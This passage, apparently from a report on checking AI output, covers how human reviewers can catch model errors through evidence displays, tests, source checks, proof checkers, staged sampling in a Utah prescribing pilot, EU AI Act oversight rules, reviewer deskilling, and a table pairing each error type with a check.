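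The experiment also tested what to show raters on the difficult sentences. When they saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they relied on it more appropriately, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. As the raters gained practice, though, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help began to do harm. An organisation that adopts such a procedure needs to test it again as its reviewers and models change.

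### Checks that need less judgement

If a reviewer can run a program, they can test it instead of judging whether it looks right. A test with data from the edges of a survey, for example, would have exposed the fault in Sutter's AI-written code before his talk. Choosing the tests takes skill, because a program can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody included. If the same model wrote the program and the tests, it may have overlooked the same case in both. Schwartz's experience suggests that the expert should specify the check and the model should carry it out.

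Source checking has three steps that require increasing expertise. The first is to confirm that the source exists, which takes a few minutes with a library catalogue. This would have caught the invented papers in Deloitte's report and most of the citation errors that scientists missed when they read answers about their own work. The second is to read the relevant passage and confirm that it supports the statement. The third is to check whether anything else overrides that passage. The models that found the right clause in the motorhome policy but missed the exclusion gave answers that would have passed the first two steps. A junior employee can therefore do much of the checking, but an insurance specialist has to finish it.

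A proof checker such as Lean reduces the need for judgement more than any other tool. A person or model writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small, heavily scrutinised core program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, how long it is, or how persuasive its explanation sounds. Instead of checking the whole argument, the reviewer checks only the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions.

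That remaining task needs care, because formal definitions can differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, and so does any natural number divided by zero. A theorem about the difference between two quantities may therefore be weaker than its author intended. A statement may also have conditions that nothing can satisfy. Any conclusion then follows, and the software will correctly accept a proof that establishes nothing of interest. Mathematicians can guard against both problems by testing the definitions on familiar examples and proving that at least one object meets the conditions.

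Few fields can state their questions this precisely. Pharmacy software can reject any prescription that combines simvastatin with clarithromycin, because the rule is simple, but no program can confirm that a treatment plan suits a particular patient. Separating out the parts of a document that a machine or a clerk can check is still worthwhile, because the expert can then spend the time on the rest.

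### Checking everything at first and a sample later

When an AI makes thousands of similar decisions, an organisation can review every decision at first and check fewer as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with a system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, which limits the harm from a mistake.

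The pilot began on 5 October 2026, so it is an example of a design and not yet evidence that the design works. But some arithmetic shows what each stage could establish. If a reviewer checks n decisions and finds no errors, the highest error rate e that is still reasonably compatible with that result satisfies

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly e = 3/n.

If reviewers find no errors in 100 patients' cases, the error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent, which could still mean 60 errors among 10,000 patients. Both limits double if the reviewers notice only half the errors.

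Sampling is better at detecting common problems than rare ones. If a fault affects one decision in 100 and reviewers sample 50 decisions a week, the chance that a week's sample includes at least one faulty decision is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Over four weeks, the chance rises to about 87 per cent. A harmful error that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably go unseen for years. Results from the early stages apply later only if later patients resemble the first 500 and the company doesn't replace the model. A new version should go back to the first stage.

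### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override it, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as face recognition, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

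Article 14 covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, grading students and many medical devices. It doesn't cover a firm that uses a language model to draft a market report. The Act's original timetable applied Article 14 to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

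Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do but does not set a share of errors that they must find. A hospital could give a well-trained physician a clear display and an override button, and the physician could still accept most of the AI's wrong answers. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, since its participants had learned to evaluate AI output critically. Planting known errors in reviewers' ordinary work from time to time and counting how many they catch would be a stronger way to show that oversight is effective. It would also help reviewers stay alert when real errors are rare.

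### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Several of these procedures rely on reviewers' own skills, which may decline if they seldom practise them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

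A fall of six points among experienced doctors is worrying, but the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients and the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. The fall is also in how well doctors do the task themselves, which does not show whether they became worse at judging an AI's suggestions. In the short term, review can build skill, as it did for the raters in the experiment by Jain and colleagues.

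If reviewers lost skill, the procedure of answering first would work less well, and this would be easy to miss. In the earlier example, the AI was right in 90 per cent of cases and the reviewer in 80, and about 36 per cent of their disagreements revealed an AI error. If the reviewer's accuracy falls to 70 per cent, disagreements rise from 28 to 37 per cent of cases, and only 27 per cent of them (0.10/0.37) reveal an AI error. After a while, the reviewer might reasonably start deferring to the AI. Having reviewers do some cases entirely by themselves would keep them in practice and show whether their accuracy is falling, but the AI would save no time on those cases.

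### Matching the check to the error

No single procedure catches all the errors described so far. The table lists the main types of error, the check that seems most suitable for each, and what that check can still miss.

| Type of error | Suitable check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation or quotation | Look up every source | A real source that another one overrides |
| Half-remembered fact | Ask again in a new conversation, then consult a reliable source | An error that the model and the source share |
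| Missing item or exception | Repeat the search in the original documents, with a list of what should be there | Anything that nobody thought to list |
| Faulty calculation or program | Recalculate, or run tests that the reviewer chose | Cases outside the tests |
| False step in a proof | Use a proof checker | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Rule or formula taken from a similar case | Derive it separately, or have an expert answer first | A mistake that the expert also makes |
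| Wrong judgement in an unclear case | Send cases to a person when the AI's confidence is low, with evidence but no verdict | Errors that the AI makes confidently |
| Occasional error among thousands of routine decisions | Check everything at first, then a random sample | Very rare errors, and changes after a new version |
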